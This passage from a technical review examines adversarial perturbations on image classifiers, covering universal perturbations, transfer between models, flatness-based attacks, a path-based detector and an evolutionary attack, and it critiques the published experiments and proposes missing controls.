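Kim and colleagues also fitted curves using additional ("auxiliary") images. For a curve between two perturbations of one cat image, they used up to 25 images of other cats. The control point had to raise the loss on all the images, with more weight on the original. The ends of the curve stayed the same and fooled the network on 18.2% of the test images on average.

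The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm. The last column is the linear model's prediction with equal weights on all images and c = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Auxiliary images | At least one of 50 path points | Average path point | Distance moved towards a new image's boundary, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4% | 26.0% | 0.10ε |
| 5 | 44.4% | 37.0% | 0.20ε |
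| 10 | 50.0% | 44.5% | 0.23ε |
| 15 | 56.4% | 50.6% | 0.25ε |
| 20 | 57.4% | 51.5% | 0.26ε |
| 25 | 58.2% | 53.7% | 0.27ε |

The success rate of an average point doubled, so this improvement does not come from having 50 attempts. Curves between perturbations of two cats reached a similar 53.9%. For a cat and a dog, with auxiliary images from both classes, the rate rose less steadily, from 29.7% to 44.7%.

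With 25 auxiliary images, an average point succeeded almost as often as the whole path, so the points must mostly fool the network on the same images. We would expect this if most of the curve were nearly a single perturbation, as the earlier calculation of the control point's movement suggested.

### The missing control

PGD fitted each end to one image, while the curve had 26 images to learn from. The comparison between them cannot separate the effect of the path from the effect of the extra images. A control would fit one perturbation, with no path, to the same 26 images:

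maximise Σ_k w_k L(x_k + δ, y_k), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here w_k is the weight on image k. The control should use the same weights and the same number of gradient calculations as the curve. If its perturbation also fooled the network on about 54% of unseen images, the path would have contributed nothing to transfer. If it did clearly worse, the curve's success could plausibly come from having to keep the loss high at many points. The linear model has no path, yet it predicts the same pattern of large early gains and smaller later ones.

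The closest existing experiments use universal perturbations, each meant to fool a network on most images. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) fitted one to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They raised the average loss by gradient steps and capped each image's loss so that a few images with huge losses could not dominate. The perturbation cut a wide residual network's accuracy on test images from 95.2% to about 13%. A single perturbation can do far better than 54% without any path, although this one was fitted to almost 200 times as many images and tested on a different network.

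Results from smaller sets vary so much that they cannot stand in for the control:

- *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) trained a network to generate perturbations from 50 CIFAR-10 images, and fooled a ResNet-101 on 17.1% of unseen images.
- *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) used the directions that a network's hidden layers amplify most. On ImageNet, 64 images were enough for a success rate above 40% on every network tested, and in one test 16 images gave 56%.
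- *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) obtained rates from 21% to 88% with between 10 and 100 ImageNet images, depending mainly on the scale of the perturbation's texture.

The choice of method matters even with hundreds of images. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 500 ImageNet images and a budget of 10/255 to attack a ResNet-152. Plain gradient steps fooled it on 18.9% of unseen images, while their own method fooled it on 83.9%. Before each update, their method slightly adjusts the network's weights and the images to lower the loss, so the perturbation has to succeed in harder conditions. With 10,000 images, plain gradient steps reached 90.3% and their method reached 92.9%. The control for the path experiment should therefore include a strong method as well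 as a plain one.

### Multi-attacks and the number of regions

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) tried the harder task of finding a single perturbation that gives each of many images its own randomly chosen label. For example, the same pattern might make the classifier label a cat "tree" and a tortoise "plane". Fort enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels, fed them to an ImageNet ResNet-50, and used Adam to lower the average loss for the chosen labels. With batches of up to about 160 images, every image got its chosen label within 200 steps. The largest pixel changes were well above the usual 8/255.

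From this, Fort estimated how many separate regions of high confidence surround an image:

1. Suppose that N such regions lie within reach of each image, and that each region offers one perturbation to try.
2. With C classes, a perturbation gives one image its chosen label with probability 1/C, and all n images their chosen labels with probability (1/C)ⁿ.
3. At least one perturbation should succeed if N(1/C)ⁿ is 1 or more, so N must be about Cⁿ.

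For 100 images and 1,000 classes, this gives 10³⁰⁰ regions. Fort states the result more loosely as 10^O(100), meaning an exponent on the order of hundreds.

The weak point is the assumption that each region offers only one perturbation to try. Moving around inside one image's region can change the labels of all the other images. Suppose there are n images and two classes, and each image has one flat boundary at distance d, with all the boundaries perpendicular to each other. A perturbation of length just over d√n can then produce any of the 2ⁿ combinations of labels. Fort's formula would give 2ⁿ regions around each image, but each image has only two. The experiment shows that a huge number of label combinations are possible, which is compatible with a few large, connected regions.

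Multi-attacks also don't require directions that images share. The undefended ResNet-50 described earlier had a median margin of about one-nineteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget. In the linear model with c = 0, that budget would be enough to cause errors on 19², or 361, unrelated images at once. Choosing each wrong label is harder than causing any error, but this estimate makes success on 160 images less surprising. Fort also found that images of random noise were about as easy to attack together as real images, and that networks trained on random labels were easier to attack than networks trained on real labels.

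Another of Fort's tests gives more direct evidence about a region's shape. Fort adjusted a perturbation P so that adding any whole multiple of it from P to 60P to a picture of a bird gave the label "nematode". The label also held between these multiples and up to about 160P. At least one region is therefore very long in one direction, although most of that line lies far outside the usual limits on perturbation size.

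Fort later worked on a different description of the same space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They measured how many directions the resulting images spread out in, using the participation ratio:

(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

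Each λ_j is the variance of the images along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a maximum of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. They conclude that each class's high-confidence set fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. This would help explain why one perturbation can meet so many conditions. But random noise already has a ratio close to 3,072, so the result may largely reflect the starting images. The ratio also doesn't show whether the set is connected, because scattered points can vary in just as many directions.

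### Directions of error that images share

Success on unseen images is better evidence of shared directions, because the attacker cannot adapt the perturbation to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbations by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, they added the smallest change that made it succeed, then brought the total back within the budget. With 10,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the resulting perturbations fooled six networks on 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

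To look for the cause, they found the shortest adversarial perturbation of each image, which points at the nearest boundary. A small number of directions accounted for much of the variation among these perturbations. They then drew a random perturbation from the space spanned by the leading 100 directions and tried it on other images. All the perturbations below had the same ℓ2 length, about four times the usual limit for ImageNet.

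| Perturbation | Images on which CaffeNet changed its label |
|---|---|
| random direction in the whole space | 10% |
| random direction in the shared 100-dimensional space | 38% |
| universal perturbation | 85% |

Restricting the choice to 100 of roughly 150,000 dimensions nearly quadrupled the success rate without any further optimisation. This agrees with the finding that decision boundaries near different images curve strongly along some of the same directions. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) also reports that perturbations have a low-rank structure, and that black-box attacks become more efficient when their random search is confined to a low-rank subspace.

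There is more than one shared direction. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the order of the images, they got universal perturbations that were almost perpendicular. They then retrained a network on images altered by a pool of ten universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, and repeating the process brought no further improvement. Nobody in this line of work has tested whether two such perturbations can be joined by a path along which most images stay misclassified. That test would extend the question about one image to a whole dataset.

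How widely images share these directions seems to depend on the task. In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, perturbations made from 1,000 images of a single ImageNet class had a success rate of 79% at the first texture setting, compared with 80% for those made from one image from each of 1,000 classes. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) found more specialised perturbations in microscope images of tissue. A perturbation fitted to one image left accuracy on unseen images at 95%. One fitted to a whole tissue class cut accuracy on unseen images of that class to 29.8%, but was specific to that class. The auxiliary images in the single-image path experiment were all cats, so the experiment may have found a direction that works mainly on cats.

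A universal perturbation may succeed by resembling an image of some other class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations pushed most images towards a few dominant labels. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that such a perturbation dominates the network's prediction, while the original image behaves somewhat like random noise.

Adversarial training removes most of this shared weakness, at least on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues found that universal perturbations lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained network only slightly, from 87.3% to 86.1%, but lowered an ordinary network's accuracy to 9.2%. Attacks fitted to individual images remain much more effective. Kim and colleagues found that PGD, with the same limit on perturbation size, fooled a different adversarially trained network on 39.6% of the images that the network normally classified correctly.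 The errors that remain after adversarial training therefore seem to lie mostly in directions specific to each image.

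## Geometry and transfer to other models

Attackers often have no access to the weights of the network they want to fool, the target model. They can instead make a perturbation using their own network, the source model, and try the altered image on the target. This often works even when the two models have different architectures.

### How far apart two models' boundaries are

The simplest explanation for transfer is that the two models have decision boundaries in nearly the same place. Suppose that, in the direction of a perturbation, the source model's boundary is at distance d_S from the image and the target model's is at d_T. A perturbation longer than both distances fools both models, provided neither model's label changes back further out. The perturbation therefore transfers if it extends past the source's boundary by more than |d_T − d_S|.

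Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured these distances on MNIST for two simple linear classifiers and a small neural network. They moved from each test image towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input with a different label. For most pairs of models and directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. For two neural networks and the adversarial direction, the average distance was 1.64 and the average gap was 0.32. At these averages, a perturbation of length 2 would cross both boundaries, and the perturbations they used had a length of 5.

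When the target model was trained with an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still too small to prevent transfer. The later method of PGD training moves the boundary much further, as the CIFAR-10 distances showed.

ImageNet models agree less closely. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, compared the loss gradients of two related networks, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, on the same images. The gradients were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.016.

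In the linear model from earlier sections, c is now the cosine between the directions to the two models' boundaries, both at distance d. As before, some perturbation fools both models once the budget reaches d√(2/(1 + c)). But a perturbation aimed straight at the source's boundary moves only c times its length towards the target's, so it needs a length of d/c to transfer, which is large when c is small.

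| c | Budget at which some perturbation fools both | Length at which the source's own perturbation transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d |
| 0.5 | 1.15d | 2d |
| 0.1 | 1.35d | 10d |
| 0.016 | 1.40d | 63d |

Perturbations that fool both models can therefore exist even if the models have little in common. Finding one is hard for an attacker who has access only to the source model.

A large budget makes transfer easier. Transfer attacks on ImageNet usually allow ℓ∞ changes of 16/255, four times the limit in the path experiments. For an image with 150,528 values, this permits an ℓ2 length of about 24, more than 200 times the median margin given earlier for ResNet-50. By the linear estimate, even a cosine of 0.016 would be enough. However, Zeng and colleagues measured much longer distances. Along the sign of Inception-v3's gradient, the boundary of Inception-v4 was on average about 40 brightness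 steps away, compared with a budget of 16, so the linear estimate evidently fails over such distances.

### Perpendicular directions that two models share

Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many independent directions of error two models have in common. Let g be the source's loss gradient at the image. Their method looks for as many perpendicular perturbations r₁, …, r_k of length ε as possible, each of which should raise the loss by at least γ:

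g·r_i ≥ γ

The cosine between each r_i and g must therefore be at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖). The squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so kα² ≤ 1, and there can be at most 1/α² such perturbations. The method reaches this limit (rounded down) by tilting all of them away from the gradient by the same angle. It tries several values of γ and keeps the one that yields the most errors.

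With two fully connected MNIST networks and perturbations of length up to 5, the method found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations per image that fooled the source. About 25 of them also fooled the target, which is why the shared space is described as 25-dimensional. With two convolutional networks, an average of 15 fooled the source and 2 also fooled the target.

Many perpendicular perturbations can cross a single flat boundary, so these numbers do not imply many separate regions of error. For a flat boundary at distance d and a perturbation budget ε, the maximum is (ε/d)² perpendicular perturbations of this kind. With d = 1 and ε = 5 the maximum is 25, and halving the budget reduces it to six. Paiton and colleagues' search on CIFAR-10 counts something different, since it would find only one direction for a flat boundary.

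Tramèr and colleagues then drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by the directions they had found. For the fully connected networks, these fooled the source model 99% of the time and the target model 89%. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%. A flat boundary would explain these rates if the perturbations combined the directions using only positive weights, because such a combination, scaled to length 5, points at least as closely along the gradient as its components do. If the weights could have either sign, about half the perturbations would point away from the boundary, and a rate of 99% would require errors on the opposite side of the image too.

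Another of their searches shows that perturbations can be connected on the source model without transferring. The search was restricted to the polytope around the image and required one chosen wrong class to outscore the right one, so every point on the straight line between any two solutions is also misclassified. Only 17% of the perturbations from this search transferred, compared with 95% for a single gradient step. For 70% of the images, none of the perpendicular perturbations it found fooled the target model.

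### A dataset on which perturbations do not transfer

Some shared directions come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues used only the 3s and 7s in MNIST and shifted each image a distance of 4 towards the wrong class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The attack uses no model, but it reduced the accuracy of every model they tried.

| Model | Original images | Shifted images |
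|---|---|---|
| linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They then altered the dataset to break the connection between the linear and quadratic models. They gave two central pixels values of opposite sign in every 3 and of the same sign in every 7, so that the product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly. Of the two models, only the quadratic one can compute this product.

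Both models remained easy to fool, but with different perturbations. Ordinary gradient perturbations worked on the linear model, and changes to the signs of the two pixels worked on the quadratic one. Neither kind transferred to the other model, whereas more than 60% of gradient perturbations had transferred on the original images. Two accurate models that are easy to fool therefore need not be fooled by the same perturbations.

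Combining the two perturbations fooled both models. The models' misclassification regions overlap, but each attack ends outside the overlap. The same could happen in the path experiments with pairs of images.

### The flat-maximum hypothesis

Among perturbations that fool the source, some transfer better than others. One hypothesis is that the best ones are flat maxima, surrounded by other perturbations with high loss. A one-dimensional example gives the reasoning. Near the top of a peak of height h and curvature κ, the loss at distance s from the top is

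L(s) = h − ½κs²

Suppose the target has the same loss curve as the source but shifted sideways by s. A perturbation at the source's peak then has a loss of L(s) on the target.

| Shift s | Narrow peak (h = 10, κ = 400) | Broad peak (h = 8, κ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 7.95 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

At a shift of 0.2, only the broad peak still guarantees an error with ten classes. For shifts below 0.1, the narrow peak is better because it is higher. Flatness also does not help if the target model has no corresponding peak.

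Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, turned this idea into an attack. (They are separate from the two groups led by other Qins in earlier sections.) One way to measure sharpness is the largest drop in loss within a small radius ρ of the perturbation:

S(δ) = L(x + δ) − min over ‖η‖ ≤ ρ of L(x + δ + η)

A flat maximum has a small S. Their attack, RAP, searches within the budget for the δ that maximises the lowest loss nearby, which equals L(x + δ) − S(δ). It therefore gives equal weight to increasing the loss and reducing sharpness. The name refers to η, a "reverse" perturbation that weakens the attack as much as possible.

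They tested RAP on 1,000 images with the 16/255 budget. With ResNet-50 as the source, adding RAP to a plain iterative attack raised the success rate from 79.2% to 91.5% on DenseNet-121 and from 34.6% to 57.0% on Inception-v3. With VGG-16 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target, however, the rate fell slightly, from 53.7% to 53.0%. Their plots of the surrounding loss used ResNet-50 as the source, so it is unclear whether RAP found flatter maxima on VGG-16 that did not transfer, or failed to find them.

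### Flatness and transfer measured together

Later attacks optimise for flatness in other ways. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced PGN, which penalises large loss gradients near the perturbation. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) measured flatness and transfer for nine attacks, including their own, NCS. For each perturbation, they sampled 100 nearby points and averaged the change in loss divided by the distance. A low value of this "loss slope" means a flat neighbourhood. The table shows five of the nine attacks, of which MI and EMI are momentum methods that do not optimise for flatness directly.

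| Attack | Loss slope, ResNet-50 source | Transfer | Loss slope, Inception-v3 source | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 0.440 | 58.3% | 0.299 | 48.5% |
| EMI | 0.369 | 79.1% | 0.230 | 79.3% |
| RAP | 0.065 | 79.6% | 0.051 | 79.7% |
| PGN | 0.100 | 89.4% | 0.095 | 89.4% |
| NCS | 0.063 | 94.0% | 0.034 | 92.1% |

Across all nine attacks, the rank correlation between slope and transfer was −0.90 on ResNet-50 and −0.87 on Inception-v3, so flatter perturbations generally transferred better. But RAP's perturbations were about five times as flat as EMI's and transferred no better from either source model. On ResNet-50, RAP's and NCS's perturbations were almost equally flat, but their transfer rates differed by 14 percentage points.

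The attacks also differ in how much computation they use. MI computes one gradient per step. According to Qiu and colleagues, EMI needs about 20 times as much computation as MI, PGN about 40 times and RAP about 250 times. Averaging many gradients could improve both flatness and transfer without one causing the other.

The published settings for NCS make this more plausible. The attack averages gradients from 20 points near the perturbation and penalises the spread of their losses, but the penalty's weight is only about 0.0006, so it can hardly affect the result. However, NCS also moves each point towards lower loss before computing its gradient, which may favour flat regions indirectly.

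Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, propose that some perturbations only appear flat. They lie on a small level patch with steep drops close by, so a measure that looks only at the patch misses the danger. (This is a different group from the Zhangs of earlier sections.) Their remedy combines the largest drop in loss nearby with the steepest gradient nearby. With Inception-v3 as the source, their attack, AFA, compares as follows:

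| Target | RAP | PGN | AFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 80.6% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 85.6% | 89.9% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 23.7% | 50.7% | 56.7% |

These gains do not show that deceptive flatness was the problem. AFA's flatness terms have a total weight of about 0.003, while the gradients at three extra points near each sample have a weight of 1 each. The attack did much worse without those extra gradients. The direct evidence that the maxima are flatter is a set of pictures of the loss around a few images.

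Changing the definition of flatness can also make little difference. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier attacks concentrate too much on the sharpest nearby direction. Its alternative compares the current gradient with an average of past ones. This improved on PGN's average success rate across eight models by 1.0 percentage point with Inception-v3 as the source, 0.4 with ResNet-50 and 0.3 with DenseNet-121.

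Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* that searching for flatness can lead to a lower peak and so a weaker attack. The first part of the one-dimensional example shows this, since the narrow peak gives the stronger attack if the models differ only slightly. A fair test of flatness would compare perturbations with the same loss on the source model.

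Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, measured a perturbation's stability by sliding it across the image by up to five pixels in each direction and counting how many of the 121 positions still fooled the source model. Attacks with more stable perturbations tended to transfer better. A finely patterned perturbation can be almost perpendicular to a copy of itself shifted by one pixel, so this test can cover perturbations much farther apart in the ball than the usual flatness measures do. Unlike a path test, it doesn't check the perturbations between the shifted copies.

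### A bound with flatness and a gap between models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, proved a bound that contains both flatness and the difference between models. Let R be the average failure of an attack over a set of models, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the attacker wants it low. With high probability over the choice of source models,

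R_target ≤ R_source + S + D/c₁ + c₂r + e

S is the largest rise in R_source within a radius ρ of the perturbation, so it is small at a flat maximum. D measures how differently source and target models respond to perturbations that work well on the sources, where r specifies how well they must work. The constants c₁ and c₂ must satisfy a further condition. The last term, e, accounts for the attacker having only a limited number of source models.

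Like the one-dimensional example, the bound shows that flatness is not enough by itself. If the target responds very differently, D is large and the guarantee is weak no matter how small S is. An attacker who doesn't know the target cannot measure D.

The bound is also too loose to predict success rates. For an image with 150,528 values and ρ equal to the budget, e drops below 1 only with more than 26,000 source models. With fewer models, the bound does not rule out the attack failing completely. A larger ρ would reduce e, but it would also increase S, because the neighbourhood would include more perturbations that fail.

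Zheng and colleagues use the theory mainly to choose source models. They combine convolutional networks with transformer-like ones, and ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. They also save several versions of each network during training. This draws on mode connectivity in weight space, since a connected valley of low loss can contain accurate networks that make different predictions.

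### Averaging gradients along a path

Some transfer attacks do use paths through input space, but for a different purpose. They borrow from integrated gradients, a technique for explaining a network's predictions. It follows the straight path from a baseline image b, such as a black one, to the image x and averages the gradient along the way:

G = ∫₀¹ ∇L(b + t(x − b)) dt

The average gradient G satisfies G·(x − b) = L(x) − L(b), so it accounts for the whole change in loss between the two images. A sharp local bend in the loss affects G much less than it affects the gradient at that point.

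MuMoDIG, an attack by Ren and others, averages gradients along several such paths. Zhang and colleagues included it in their comparison without the image transformations it normally uses. When transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, it succeeded on 78.3% of images, compared with 66.4% for GI-MI, a momentum attack, and 82.5% for NCS, which averages over random points around the perturbation. MuMoDIG and NCS both used 20 points in each of ten steps. NCS did better than MuMoDIG in 23 of 24 pairings of different convolutional source and target models.

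The gains over GI-MI therefore suggest that averaging is useful, but not that points on a path are especially good ones to average. They also don't show that adversarial perturbations are connected, because the path runs from a baseline image to the image under attack, and the network may label much of it correctly.

Scattered points might work better for a reason that a simple model illustrates. Suppose the source's gradient at each point is the sum of a part shared with the target and a part specific to the source. If the specific parts at N points were unrelated, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √N. Zeng and colleagues averaged gradients at 20 points on the source's decision boundary, which could have multiplied the cosine with the target's gradient by up to 4.5. The cosine rose only from 0.018 for a single boundary point to 0.023, so much of the specific part must have been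 the same at all 20 points. The specific parts are probably even more alike at points along one line.

### The missing cross-model test

It is unclear whether the points on an optimised path between two perturbations also fool other models. Kim and colleagues tested their curves on new images but on the same network, and the attacks above produce single perturbations. The closest evidence comes from Tramèr and colleagues, whose random mixtures fooled the target model on MNIST 89% of the time. Those mixtures come from a space built around the source model's gradient, so they do not show what happens between two perturbations from separate PGD runs.

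A direct test could use one source and three targets: a copy of the source trained from different starting weights, another convolutional network, and a vision transformer. For each image and target:

1. Run PGD repeatedly on the source, and keep pairs of perturbations that fool both models.
2. Join each pair by a straight path, and check both models' labels at points evenly spaced along its length.
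3. Where the straight path fails on either model, fit a curve using only the source and check both models again.
4. Where that curve fails on the target, fit another curve using both models.

If the starting perturbations fool both models, both ends of the path lie in the overlap between the models' error regions. If the curve fitted to the source model leaves this overlap but the one fitted to both models stays inside it, the perturbations belong to one shared region that fitting to the source alone did not find. If both curves leave the overlap, the shared errors may lie in separate regions, or the search may have missed a path.

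Whether path points transfer better than ordinary perturbations is a separate question, which researchers can test only with perturbations they have not selected for transfer. They should compare an average path point with a single perturbation from PGD and one from an attack that averages nearby gradients, keeping the perturbation size and the number of gradient calculations the same for all three. Measuring S at each path point would also test Kim and colleagues' suggestion that curves pass through flatter regions, provided the points compared have similar loss on the source.

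The experiment would need far more cases than the 25 per setting used in the original path tests. When success rates are near 50%, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,600 images per method, or fewer if every method attacks the same images.

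## Using path geometry to detect attacks and test defences

The loss tends to rise much higher on a straight path from an attacked image to an ordinary image of the predicted class than on a path that starts from an unattacked image. Vrabel and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that flags suspicious images but does not correct their labels. Kim and colleagues used curved paths in an attack for testing defences.

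### A detector that uses the loss along a path

The detector needs one reference image per class, to which the network gives a low loss. It processes each input in four steps:

1. Find the class that the network predicts for the input.
2. Compute the loss for that class at points along the straight path from the input to the reference image.
3. Add the network's scores for the input, sorted from highest to lowest.
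4. Compare this list of numbers with lists from known clean and attacked images, and classify the input according to its nearest neighbours.

Vrabel and colleagues tested the detector on VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using an existing benchmark with five non-targeted attacks. FGSM takes one step, while BIM and PGD take many. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The benchmark also includes five other detectors, most of which examine the network's internal activations. The table compares the path detector's accuracy with that of the best other detector for each attack.

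| Attack | CIFAR-10, path detector | CIFAR-10, best other | CIFAR-100, path detector | CIFAR-100, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
| BIM | 95.2% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
| PGD | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

Vrabel and colleagues write that their method outperforms the others on the more advanced attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. This is true in three of the four comparisons, all except DeepFool on CIFAR-100.

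The figures in the "best other" columns come from more than one detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector that did best on FGSM reached only 69.9% on Carlini–Wagner. The benchmark also gave the rivals an advantage by tuning them separately for each attack, while the path detector used the same settings throughout. Even so, the best all-round rival on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.0% over the five attacks, compared with 88.4% for the path detector.

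Even with 93.7% accuracy, the detector can produce mostly false alarms. If it were wrong equally often on clean and attacked images, and one image in 1,000 were attacked, it would flag about 67 clean images for every attacked image it caught.

### Why the detector misses one-step attacks

Vrabel and colleagues attribute the pattern to the attacks' objectives. FGSM, BIM and PGD only raise the loss for the true class, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also push the image towards a particular wrong class, which they argue creates a more distinct barrier. But the detector did far better on BIM and PGD than on FGSM, although all three have the same objective, and on CIFAR-10 it even did better on BIM than on Carlini–Wagner.

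The number of attack steps seems to explain the results better. An attack with many steps usually makes the network very confident in one wrong class, so the loss for that class starts near zero and rises as the perturbation weakens along the path. A single-step attack probably produces a wider range of confidence levels, and some of the resulting curves may resemble those of clean images.

The detector may catch DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner for a simpler reason. Both attacks keep the perturbation small, so they tend to stop just past the decision boundary, where the predicted class is only slightly more probable than the true one. If these two classes share nearly all the probability, the loss for the predicted class starts at about 0.69, whereas for most clean images it starts near zero. The first point on the curve could then be enough to detect the attack, without the rest of the path.

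Vrabel and colleagues found that the detector did not need the sorted scores for these two attacks. This does not rule out the simpler explanation, because the first point of the curve contains the same information about low confidence. Their barrier measurements on ImageNet do not rule it out either, since those attacks were targeted and designed to reach a low loss in the target class.

Researchers could check whether the curve's shape helps detection by training one detector on the first loss value alone and another on the curve after subtracting that value from every point. If the first value alone worked as well as the full curve, the results would show only that these attacks stop near the boundary, which follows from their design.

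### Attackers who know about the detector

Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that their detector could fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. They did not test any because the detector is not differentiable. A tiny change to the image usually leaves its nearest neighbours the same, so an attacker has no gradient to follow through the nearest-neighbour step.

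Earlier defences suggest that a component without a useful gradient gives little protection. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had already faced some adaptive attack. They describe how attackers can approximate the gradient of a non-differentiable component, or use a search that needs no gradients. In the path detector, only the comparison with neighbours lacks a useful gradient, since the losses along the path change smoothly with the input.

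One of the thirteen defences also used blends of images. *Mixup Inference* (2019) mixes the input x with an image x_s from a sampled class, and gives the network

λx + (1 − λ)x_s

where λ is a fixed proportion. The aim is to disrupt a perturbation that works only on x itself. Moving along the path in the barrier detector has a similar effect. Tramèr and colleagues defeated *Mixup Inference* by attacking the complete defence, including the mixing step.

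A perturbation could evade the path detector only if it caused an error at full strength and still kept the loss low when weakened and blended with the reference image. The blind spots that Balasubramanian and colleagues found come close to meeting these conditions. On the standard ResNet-50, the average confidence along their straight paths corresponds to a loss of about 0.04, far below the typical peak for attacked images.

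The blind spots were slightly outside the usual ℓ2 budget, and nobody ran the path detector on them. Still, they show that a misclassified image need not have a barrier between it and the class it is mistaken for. Vrabel and colleagues measured barriers using attacks that were not designed to avoid them.

### Curved paths in an evolutionary attack

An evolutionary attack improves a population of candidate perturbations over many generations. In each generation it favours the candidates that most reduce the network's confidence in the true label, combines them in pairs, and makes small random changes. Such attacks usually combine two "parents" by copying each pixel value from one or the other at random. MoCo-EA, built by Kim and colleagues, instead fits a Bézier curve between the parents, samples points along it, and keeps the best point from each half.

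They compared the two versions on undefended networks. An evaluation in the table means running the network once on one image.

| Dataset and norm | Success, plain | Success, MoCo-EA | Average evaluations, plain | Average evaluations, MoCo-EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 100% | 12,329 | 628 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 6.7% | 100% | 28,052 | 513 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 56.7% | 100% | 13,966 | 375 |
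| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 100% | 16,446 | 375 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 13.3% | 100% | 26,103 | 375 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 33.3% | 100% | 20,143 | 340 |

The improvement is large, but it cannot come from paths between successful perturbations. The attack stops as soon as any candidate fools the network, so any two parents it joins have both failed. The result therefore does not show a practical benefit of connected adversarial perturbations, although Kim and colleagues present it as one.

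The gradients are a more likely cause, since MoCo-EA uses them to fit its curves and the plain attack uses none. On ImageNet, no image needed more than one generation, so a single round of curve fitting was enough. Population size did not matter much either, since success on CIFAR-10 was 100% with 15, 30 or 45 candidates. A fairer baseline would apply the same number of gradient steps directly to the candidates, without curves.

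The evaluation counts also omit the backward passes that compute gradients. With 30 candidates, a full generation of MoCo-EA takes 345 forward and 225 backward passes, whereas a generation of the plain attack takes 30 forward passes. MoCo-EA still takes far fewer passes overall. For ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, it takes about 600 forward and backward passes combined, 96% fewer than the plain attack.

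PGD needs even less computation. A 40-step run takes 40 forward and 40 backward passes, so one generation of MoCo-EA takes about as much computation as seven PGD runs. PGD had already found the successful perturbations used in the path tests on these undefended networks, so beating a gradient-free attack there is little evidence of MoCo-EA's value for testing defences.

### The small lead over AutoAttack

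Kim and colleagues also compared MoCo-EA with AutoAttack, a standard test that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss
- a targeted version of the same method with a different loss
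- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

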